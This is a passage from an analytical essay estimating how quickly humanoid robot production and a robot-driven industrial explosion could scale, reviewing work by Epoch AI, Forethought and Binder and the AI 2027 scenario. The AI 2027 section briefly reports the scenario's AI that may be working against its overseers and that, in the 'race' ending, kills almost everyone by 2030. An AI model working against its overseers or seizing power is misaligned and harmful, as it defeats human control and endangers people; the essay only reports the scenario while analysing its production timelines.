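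Most buyers still don't use humanoids for ordinary manual work. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, performances, research and the collection of training data made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing made up 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) quotes a Counterpoint analyst as saying that factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

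By contrast, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes the founder of another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, who puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. The two firms may classify the same robots differently, since a robot that a company rents out for shows could count as commercial. Either way, carmakers were still testing only single-digit or double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

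### How much wars sped up production

Denain and Rivière estimated the effect of a leap in robots' abilities by looking at six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. They compared how fast yearly output grew before and after each shock. The last column of the table shows the growth rate after the shock divided by the rate before it.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
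|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.74 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.65 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.19 |

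The planes, tanks and shells give the range of 1.4 to 2.2 that Denain and Rivière apply to robots. Synthetic rubber is far above that range, but there is good reason to leave it out. The American industry started from almost nothing, so its first plants multiplied output many times over. Even with massive government funding, building the industry took four years.

Drones fall below the range, although the study's summary mentions them as an example of such a shock. The figure also seems too low for FPV drones, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Denain and Rivière report that FPV drone production went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. If output had grown by a factor of 1.32 a year, the workshops would already have been making about 870,000 a year three years earlier. The row may therefore describe drones of all kinds, in which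 case the acceleration for FPV drones alone was probably much higher.

Applying the range to quadrupeds raises their yearly growth from 2.3 times to between 3.2 and 5.1 times. Output would then double every five to seven months, close to the study's five to eight. Denain and Rivière give a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and ordinary drones.

For humanoids, the calculation starts at the end of 2027 with 200,000 robots a year and a doubling time of nine months, which is growth of 2.52 times a year. If the shock multiplies that growth by a, output after three years is

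200,000 × (2.52 × a)³.

This gives 8.8 million humanoids a year if *a* is 1.4 and 34 million if *a* is 2.2. Denain and Rivière round the range to 10–30 million.

This method probably overestimates humanoid output. It multiplies the growth of an industry that is already growing unusually fast by an acceleration observed mostly in slower-growing ones, which gives growth of 3.5 to 5.5 times a year. Growth at the lower rate would be faster than in four of the six wartime cases after their shocks, and growth at the upper rate would be faster than in all six. If humanoid output grew only as fast as output of shells, planes and tanks did after their shocks, it would reach between 1 million and 18 million a year by the end of 2030.

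Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the wartime cases overstate or understate how fast robot factories could be built. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or rubber, so companies would spend more to remove delays. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. American car factories, for example, switched to military vehicles, and output fell sharply once the demand ended.

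### How long a factory takes

Denain and Rivière also estimated the buildings, workers and parts that a large increase in robot production would require, because wartime growth rates don't show what would slow a robot maker in particular.

Constructing the building is the smaller part of opening a factory. Engineers also have to install and test precision equipment and work out the production process, and workers have to learn it. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, which is very fast.

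| Type of project | Time before production starts |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, with unlimited money | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usual case | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Conversion of an existing American car factory | 6–10 months |

Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric car production. Conversions could therefore save Western companies more than a year. They save little time in China, where building a new factory takes about as long as converting an old one.

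A company can speed up an existing production line while it waits for a new one. The trade site CNMRA reports that the American company Figure went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in 120 days. The line became 24 times faster, but Figure expected to make about 55 robots a week, only 8 to 11 times what one a day would give, presumably because the line doesn't run around the clock.

To estimate how much factory space 10 million humanoids a year would need, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, a factory owned by the robot maker Agility. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it will reach 60% of the target, or 6,000, so

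6,000 / 70,000 ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year,

10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet.

Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, assuming each makes 0.09 robots per square foot a year. That is a sensible guess for a mature robot factory, since car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. RoboFab was making only 150 to 500 humanoids a year at the time, and at its output per square foot, the same production would need 13 to 43 times as much space. But RoboFab had just opened, and new factories use their space inefficiently.

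Staffing is less certain. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the 20 factories, and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, based on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square foot, the 20 factories would need about 790,000. Large factories should need fewer workers per robot, but even half of 790,000 would be more than three times the top of their range. Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction.

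Knutsson's *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes a new specialised line with 24 stages and 77 inspection checks that can finish a humanoid every half hour, or up to 10,000 a year. Making 10 million a year would require a thousand such lines.

### Why reducers limit humanoid output

These factories would also need parts, the scarcest of which are reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number in one humanoid. This gives the most humanoids the world could make each year if robots got the entire supply of that component.

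| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for load-bearing joints such as the thighs | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | about 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025. Other industries also buy these gearboxes, so the real limit is lower. The world already makes enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for a hundredfold increase in robot production.

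Humanoids also compete with quadrupeds for planetary reducers. The study's figures imply that a quadruped needs four. Denain and Rivière project from current trends that companies will be making 500,000 quadrupeds and 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. That would require about 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world now makes, so suppliers would have to expand even without a large improvement in robots' abilities. Wheeled humanoids would ease the shortage somewhat because they don't need reducers for legs.

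More complex hands would further limit how many humanoids could be built. The study assumes a fairly simple humanoid, but a hand with as many joints as the one on Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, a humanoid would need 56 of those gears, and the world's output would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids. Finger gears are also much smaller than the others, so existing suppliers may not be able to make them on their current machines.

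However, many of the first jobs for robots, in warehouses and light manufacturing, don't require such hands. Software can also partly compensate for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière give the example of the company Physical Intelligence, which has done precise tasks with ordinary grippers.

Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, because they need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are close to the companies that assemble the robots, and they have been expanding quickly and accepting lower profits, as Chinese makers of solar panels and batteries did. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock. After a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

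Other parts besides reducers would also be scarce at that level. The world makes enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough precise joint-position sensors for the same number. It makes enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. To make 10 million humanoids, suppliers would have to expand production of all these parts at the same time. Public data on these components is scarce and the estimates are probably low, so the true limits may be higher.

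*Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consultancy McKinsey, explains why suppliers have not already expanded. They won't invest in special production lines while orders are small, but without those lines the robots stay expensive, which keeps orders small. The parts for one humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000.

A robot that could do most manual work would give suppliers a reason to invest, and costs should then fall. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes the cost per robot drops by 20% with each doubling of output, as the cost of solar energy did. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000.

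### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, and the parts shortage eases only after the first year or so. That leaves about two years of rapid growth for humanoids and quadrupeds. Drone makers can respond faster because they don't need purpose-built factories. The table shows yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

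| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison, and more believable because they account for the year lost to construction. They are also consistent with the 1 to 18 million obtained by applying wartime growth rates directly. But the line between "clearly achievable" and "plausible" is a judgement, and Denain and Rivière warn that the error bars are wide.

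Even at the higher figures, robots would be a small part of the workforce in 2030. If output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 humanoids a year to 10 million over the three years, companies would make about 7.5 million in total, while billions of people do physical work. A robot that works 20 hours a day could do more than one person's job if it were as fast as a person, but current robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, according to Epoch AI.

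Forecasts that don't assume a sudden leap are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, according to The Straits Times. If suppliers expand as Denain and Rivière expect them to even without a shock, they could make enough reducers to meet all these forecasts.

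Weak demand may therefore hold production back more than a lack of parts, at least for now. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, Agility's former chief product officer, doubts that anyone has found a use for several thousand humanoids in one building. The article estimates that a humanoid needs about as many components as four industrial arms, so the roughly 500,000 arms that factories installed in 2023 correspond to about 125,000 humanoids, more than companies are likely to sell in 2026. Epoch AI's study assumes that the demand exists, so its three years begin only when robots become much more useful.

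Denain and Rivière assume that companies can start building factories for a capable robot straight away. If the hardware still needed a redesign, as Optimus's hands did in 2026, companies would have to wait or risk equipping factories for the wrong design.

Two other omissions make the estimates too low for a world with very advanced AI. The study mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots. These robots could raise output by assembling parts, speeding up construction and collecting training data, though Denain and Rivière expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production. The study also assumes ordinary people manage the expansion. A superintelligent AI would probably raise output from the start, because it could plan 20 factories at once, spot shortages early and help suppliers redesign scarce parts. It could do less to shorten the time needed to install and test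 the machines.

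## Forethought's industrial explosion: how fast robots could make more robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) studies the case that Epoch AI mostly left out, in which robots build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe physical production rising rapidly in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots take over the factories and make more robots. Eventually, very small machines build things far faster than factories can. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

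Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it, but a company that has designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them. They also estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots every one to four years.

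### Human workers with AI instructions

An AI without a robot body can still direct human workers. It can watch and listen through a phone the worker wears, point out mistakes and explain the next step. It can also compare thousands of workers, improve the process for a whole factory, and change the plan of a large project when one part runs late. None of this requires better robots, so it could start as soon as the AI is good enough.

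Robotics laboratories could use the same method. Some of RoboBuilder's robots failed on the real course because the builder had fitted the gears too tightly, and an AI watching through a camera might have noticed the mistake.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough factors to estimate how much physical output could rise.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
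| Better-run organizations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

All three factors look generous. In one of the studies behind the first, the standard deviation of workers' output is 20% of the average. Only about one worker in 700 is three standard deviations above the average, which means producing 1.6 times as much. An AI can teach everyone that worker's method, but it can't give them the same strength or dexterity.

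The second factor is the most doubtful. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, uses a figure much lower than threefold in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A plant that outperforms 90% of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. But he attributes only a third of the differences between plants to things an AI could change, such as management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement errors. By that reckoning, better management would raise output by roughly 15%.

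As for the third factor, a country can double its manual workforce only if no more than half of its workers already do manual work. If 60% do, the manual workforce can grow by at most two-thirds.

More cautious factors of 1.6, 1.15 and 1.5 would multiply output by about 2.8. An economy growing by 3% a year takes 35 years to expand that much, so the first stage would be a huge change even if the tenfold estimate is far too high.

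Workers also need machines. A factory that runs one eight-hour shift five days a week could run at most 4.2 times as many hours, and a gear-cutting machine that already runs day and night won't make many more gears even if its operator gets better instructions. A tenfold rise in output would therefore require new machines as well as better use of existing ones. In robotics research, AI-directed technicians could build and repair many more prototypes, but endurance tests would take as long as before.

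### How soon the number of robots could double

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The factories must together be able to make more of everything they contain, but no single robot needs to copy itself. One factory might make gears, another motors and another the machines that cut gears. Many of the machines would be cranes, trucks and robotic arms rather than humanoids.

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots could do all physical work and AI managed everything, but the machines were otherwise no better than today's.

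One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value (Davidson and Hadshar write billions, evidently a slip). If all that value were new buildings and equipment, then

time to double ≈ 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the time it takes to build factories, but AI management could also make factories two to four times as productive. Taking both into account, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year or less.

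The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, each new factory has to pay for itself much sooner. Allowing for this and for the extra cost of building quickly raises the estimate to one to two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management might halve that.

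Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, though the adjustments are mostly guesses. The main text of *The Industrial Explosion* also says the first doublings would take around a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". One year is therefore near the fast end of what Davidson and Hadshar consider likely.

### Why each doubling might be shorter than the last

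Todd's assumption that robots get cheaper by a fixed percentage each time output doubles is an example of an experience curve. If d is the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost, then after n doublings

cost = starting cost × 2^(−n/d).

When robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots grows twice as fast. The doubling time therefore falls in proportion to the cost.

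Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data for robots, so they collected values of d for other products. The value is 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips improved far faster, with a value of 0.2. The figures for the economy and chips are measured in doublings of research spending, not production, so applying them to robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that d for robots is probably between 1 and 5.

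Suppose the world has 10 million capable robots and the first doubling takes a year. Reaching 1 billion requires a 100-fold increase, or log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings.

| Time for each doubling | Value of d | Years from 10 million to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Always one year | no improvement | 6.6 |
| 13% less than the last | 5 | 4.6 |
| 20% less than the last | about 3 | 3.9 |
| 50% less than the last | 1 | 2.0 |

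If every doubling took 20% less time than the last, the number of robots would become infinite after five years. Something must slow the process down before then, but it's unclear how many doublings would happen first.

Experience curves come from industries in which production usually took years to double, and part of the improvement may have come from the passing of time rather than from the added production. Suppose a robot's finger gears wear out after 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous use. If output doubles once a year, engineers can correct the design before the next doubling. If output doubles every three months, the number of robots will have more than doubled before anyone sees the first worn gear.

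A billion robots would provide far more data than any manufacturer has had, and an AI could compare all of it. That should help most in finding faults that appear early and cheaper ways to make the same part. Some acceleration seems likely, but nobody has shown that a learning curve measured at one pace of production also holds at ten times that pace.

### Nanotechnology and the fastest possible doubling

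The third stage uses machines too small to see, because small things have more surface for their volume and so can take in material and be built more quickly. Populations of bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. A later Forethought podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discusses the case for weekly doublings.

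Animals show that something complicated can copy itself that quickly, but they can't build a lathe, and as Davidson and Hadshar point out, nobody knows how to program a fruit fly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that even the fastest algae can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure. An AI would have to invent machines that copy themselves as fast as living things and can do what factories do, and it is unclear how much laboratory work that would take.

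Davidson and Hadshar also extend the experience curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there would be 100 trillion of them. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. The last figure is absurd, so such a long extrapolation is weak evidence of how fast robots could actually multiply.

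### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

*The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the rough figure for American manufacturing with a calculation for the whole supply chain. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, so they show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder combined the 2017 American tables, which he divided into 398 industries, with data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses.

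One industry is enough to show the method (the numbers are invented to match his result). Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy. It also requires 70 cents' worth of factories and machines, of which 7 cents' worth wears out each year. That leaves 43 cents for new factories and machines, so the industry can grow at a rate of

0.43 / 0.70 ≈ 0.61 a year,

and it doubles in ln 2 / 0.61 ≈ 1.1 years.

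The full calculation does the same for all the industries together. Let x be the list of their outputs. If the economy reinvests everything and every industry grows at the same rate λ, then

x = Ax + Dx + λBx.

Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and λBx is the new equipment needed for growth. The highest growth rate λ that such an economy can sustain is its von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

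The first version of the calculation assumes free labour, meaning that workers cost nothing and never run out. Binder then adds the cost of robots and computers, and other things that slow growth. The table gives doubling times with equipment used as much as it is today and with equipment running day and night except during maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Equipment used as today | Equipment used day and night |
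|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Also construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also people consuming about half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows, because most of what it builds is ordinary industrial equipment. Binder assumes that a robot's body costs $30,000. If robots cost ten times as much and also needed ten times as much computing power, the economy in the second row would still double in 2.1 years with equipment used as it is today. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%, while robots would make up only 1.4%.

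Other countries' tables give similar results, with free-labour doubling times from about 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method.

The more important assumption is that robots can do every job in the supply chain, from repairing a blast furnace to installing a transformer. Binder tells a commenter that he assumes the research needed to create such robots is already done. His figure of one year per doubling therefore applies only after that research has succeeded, and forecasters can't use it to estimate how long the research will take.

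The first doubling would also take longer than a year, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at the maximum rate. It would first have to expand its machinery and metal industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production would take about four or five years to double under plausible assumptions. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, the second doubling would take another 2.3 years. In a more optimistic version, without construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

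### Why waiting matters more in a faster economy

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that robots can change how factories work. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older production methods that used more labour and fewer machines. Binder estimates that these changes would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is most confident about removing what only humans need. The limits on how cheaply robots could build each kind of equipment are less certain, because they are engineering estimates by Claude that are not based on measurements.

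At such speeds, construction delays take up more of each doubling. Let r be the growth rate without any delay and τ the time before a new factory starts to produce. The actual growth rate g is then the solution of

g = r × e^(−gτ).

Suppose the delay τ is half a year. If r is 0.6, the delay raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.5. If better designs make r four times as large, the doubling time falls to 6.5 months, compared with 3.5 months if there were no delay. Growth is then only 2.7 times as fast as before, although the factories are four times as productive. The delay also limits the gains from experience curves, since a cheaper robot doesn't help much if the next factory opens no sooner.

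### The case that robot hardware is good enough

In the AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that "Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater and perform surgery, but each machine needed an operator, so they were worthwhile only where a person could not go. An AI operator could make them worthwhile almost anywhere.

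Robots may not need good hands either. Binder notes that people have farmed and welded with a split hook, an artificial hand with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers could also change factory work to suit the robots, for example by bolting a drill to a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip the drill and pull the trigger.

The strongest evidence against robots quickly making more robots is Tesla's trouble with Optimus, whose hands may not survive a month of hard use. But a robot can be worth using even if its parts wear out quickly. If a $30,000 robot runs around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If its hands cost $5,000 a pair and last a month, the owner would spend about $60,000 a year on hands for a robot whose work would otherwise cost about $260,000.

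That supports Binder's conclusion that flawed robots could do useful work. But each robot would use up twelve pairs of hands a year, including their gearboxes, which Epoch AI found are already the scarcest parts. Current robots work at a third to a tenth of human speed, so they would take 4 to 14 months to pay for themselves instead of six weeks. Better AI would remove most of this slowness if it comes mainly from the robots' control programs, but if weak motors or fragile fingers cause it, someone has to improve the hardware first.

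The argument therefore works best for jobs that engineers can redesign around simple grippers, including much factory work. It is weaker for repairs, where a robot has to reach into machines built for human hands.

### Energy and raw materials

A solar panel can't help to build more panels until it has generated as much energy as it took to make. If that takes P years, solar power can't grow faster than 1/P a year, even if all of it goes to factories that make panels. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts P at about 1.6 years for an economy that runs on today's solar technology, counting the equipment that makes the panels. Solar power would then take at least 1.1 years to double, and the whole economy would take about 1.4 years.

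Solar panels could generate the energy used to make them sooner if they were built to be less durable. Today's panels last about 25 years, and much of their material protects them from the weather. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year would be enough. Binder designed such a system on paper, with thin panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, and calculated that it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. When he includes the factories and their construction delays, he calculates that the system could double in as little as 16 days.

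Nobody has built this system. It relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale, and someone would have to test whether the cells last a year outdoors. Still, energy would not prevent yearly doubling even if the new panels were ten times worse than the calculation suggests.

Among raw materials, oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, while about 1,500 billion remain. The robots would have to switch to electricity or other fuels. Metals would get more expensive but wouldn't run out so soon. For an economy twice today's size, miners would have to use ore containing 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%, which requires about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. An economy ten times today's size would require 3.3 times as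 much, though manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium.

The strongest magnets for robot motors contain dysprosium, a metal that occurs mixed with other rare earths. Getting enough of it means mining and processing 50 to 100 times as much of the others. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium, but they store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them would be heavier or weaker.

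Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. That is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of any one metal would stop an industrial explosion. But an industrial explosion might allow only months to find substitutes, while past economies had decades.

### Chip plants and other slow inputs

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that factories for advanced chips could be the main obstacle. They are very complex and slow to build, and every robot depends on chips, either in its body or in a data centre. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that if chip plants take a long time to build, companies can start more earlier. The reader answers that money may not speed up such a difficult industry, and that chips could become the bottleneck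 after a few doublings even if they aren't at the start.

An input-output table can hide a shortage of one product by grouping it with others. Binder admits that his model might miss a chip shortage if chips share a category with products that are easier to make. Robots raise the same problem, because the model assumes that making them takes the same inputs as a mix of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Precision gearboxes have no category of their own in that mix, so the shortage of them that Epoch AI found cannot appear in the results.

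Delays inside the chip plants are also hard to remove. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, and Binder assumes that AI could reduce this to a third of that. Starting to build plants early would help if demand is predictable, as it should be when the number of robots doubles on a schedule. It would help less if a better design made half-finished plants obsolete.

The number of chips the robots would need is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that one server with eight graphics processors can replace more than a hundred workers, but this figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing power as he assumes.

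### Work left to people, and regulation

Some tasks may stay with people for a long time. In a preliminary paper, the economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links because they hold back total output even when fast-improving machines do most of the work. Binder replies that people could move to the unautomated tasks. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

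Moving workers to the tasks robots can't yet do works if the workers can do those tasks. The last one might be maintaining the machines in a chip plant, which very few people can do now. AI instructions through a headset could help a retrained office worker do it, so AI-directed human labor, the first stage of the industrial explosion, might still be useful when robots do nearly everything else.

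Governments could also forbid or limit the robots. Binder thinks that regulation would slow them down but could hardly stop them, because any state that allowed them would soon become much richer and better armed than its neighbours. But that state would still need chips and machine tools, and if only a few countries made these, they could control the pace together. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

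Slow permits alone would slow growth less than one might expect. Binder finds that with equipment running day and night, the economy would still double in about a year and a half even if building materials sat idle for two years on average, as they would in four-year construction projects.

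## AI 2027: which parts of a fast takeoff wait for physical production

Binder's estimates begin once robots can do every job in the supply chain. They don't cover when that would happen or how far AI could advance before then. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer to both questions in a dated story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Large numbers of new robots appear only in 2028, when the AI is already superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Because the robots come so late in the story, it is fairly easy to see what would change if they came even later.

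### From coding to robots

The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them. The table follows the "race" ending, in which they keep using it. The last column shows how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms.

| Date | Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding agents help OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 times |
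| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any person | about 50 times |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed | not given |
| 2028 | AI directs the building of robot factories | not given |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | not given |

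Even in AI 2027, research speeds up much less than the supply of AI labor grows. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. In September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think about 50 times as fast as people, but algorithmic progress is still only about 50 times as fast because experiments have to wait for computing power.

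Kokotajlo and colleagues think the AI progress they place in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### A million robots a month

In the race ending, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones in 2028, where they waive red tape and an AI plans production. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them what to install, much as in the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.

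In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect AI and builds a safer one, yet robots arrive sooner than in the race ending. The governments announce the zones in February 2028, and forecasts put output at a million robots a month by the middle of the year. If AI capability determined the timing, robots should arrive sooner in the race ending, where the AI is more capable and arrives earlier. Either the governments' decision to build matters more than the AI's capability, or the dates are only rough.

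The calculation behind the robot numbers starts from car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting 10% of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. That assumes one robot for each car, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that mature robot factories would make about as many units per square foot as car factories do. But at 0.09 robots per square foot a year, a million humanoids a month would need

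12,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 133 million square feet,

which is slightly more than all American car factories would occupy at 0.1 cars per square foot. OpenBrain would have to find most of that space in new buildings or further conversions. The million also includes vehicles and assembly-line machines, so the comparison is rough.

Epoch AI thought it plausible that production could reach 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year three years after a sudden rise in demand, but that exceeding 15 million would be very hard. In the AI 2027 scenario, production reaches 12 million robots of all kinds a year within about a year of starting.

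Factory conversions in AI 2027 go about five times as fast as those of the Second World War. At five times the speed, Ford's recent conversion in Louisville would have taken seven to nine weeks instead of eight to ten months. Tesla needed 46 days just to clear an old car line to make room for Optimus. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up is possible only if AI can shorten steps that take up at least 80% of the conversion time, and delivering, installing and testing machine tools could easily take up more than the remaining 20%.

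Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that almost a million superintelligent AIs could guide every worker by phone and track every order at every supplier. They also cite Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, although they take it "with a massive grain of salt". Even if Huang is right, a data centre consists largely of identical racks, while a robot factory needs many different machines to work together. The example is better evidence of how fast people can install finished equipment than of how fast they can get a new product into production.

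Once the zones are running, their economy would double in about a year by itself, and faster with supplies from outside. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with the account of the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They also make an argument from weight. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. If the factory weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it would weigh about

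365,000 × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons,

so it would produce its own weight in cars in about five months. But most of that weight arrives as steel and parts from other plants, which the calculation leaves out. Binder's calculation includes them and gives about a year to a year and a half. The scenario's doubling time is therefore reasonable, although the argument from weight is poor support for it.

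### Faster AI research on existing chips

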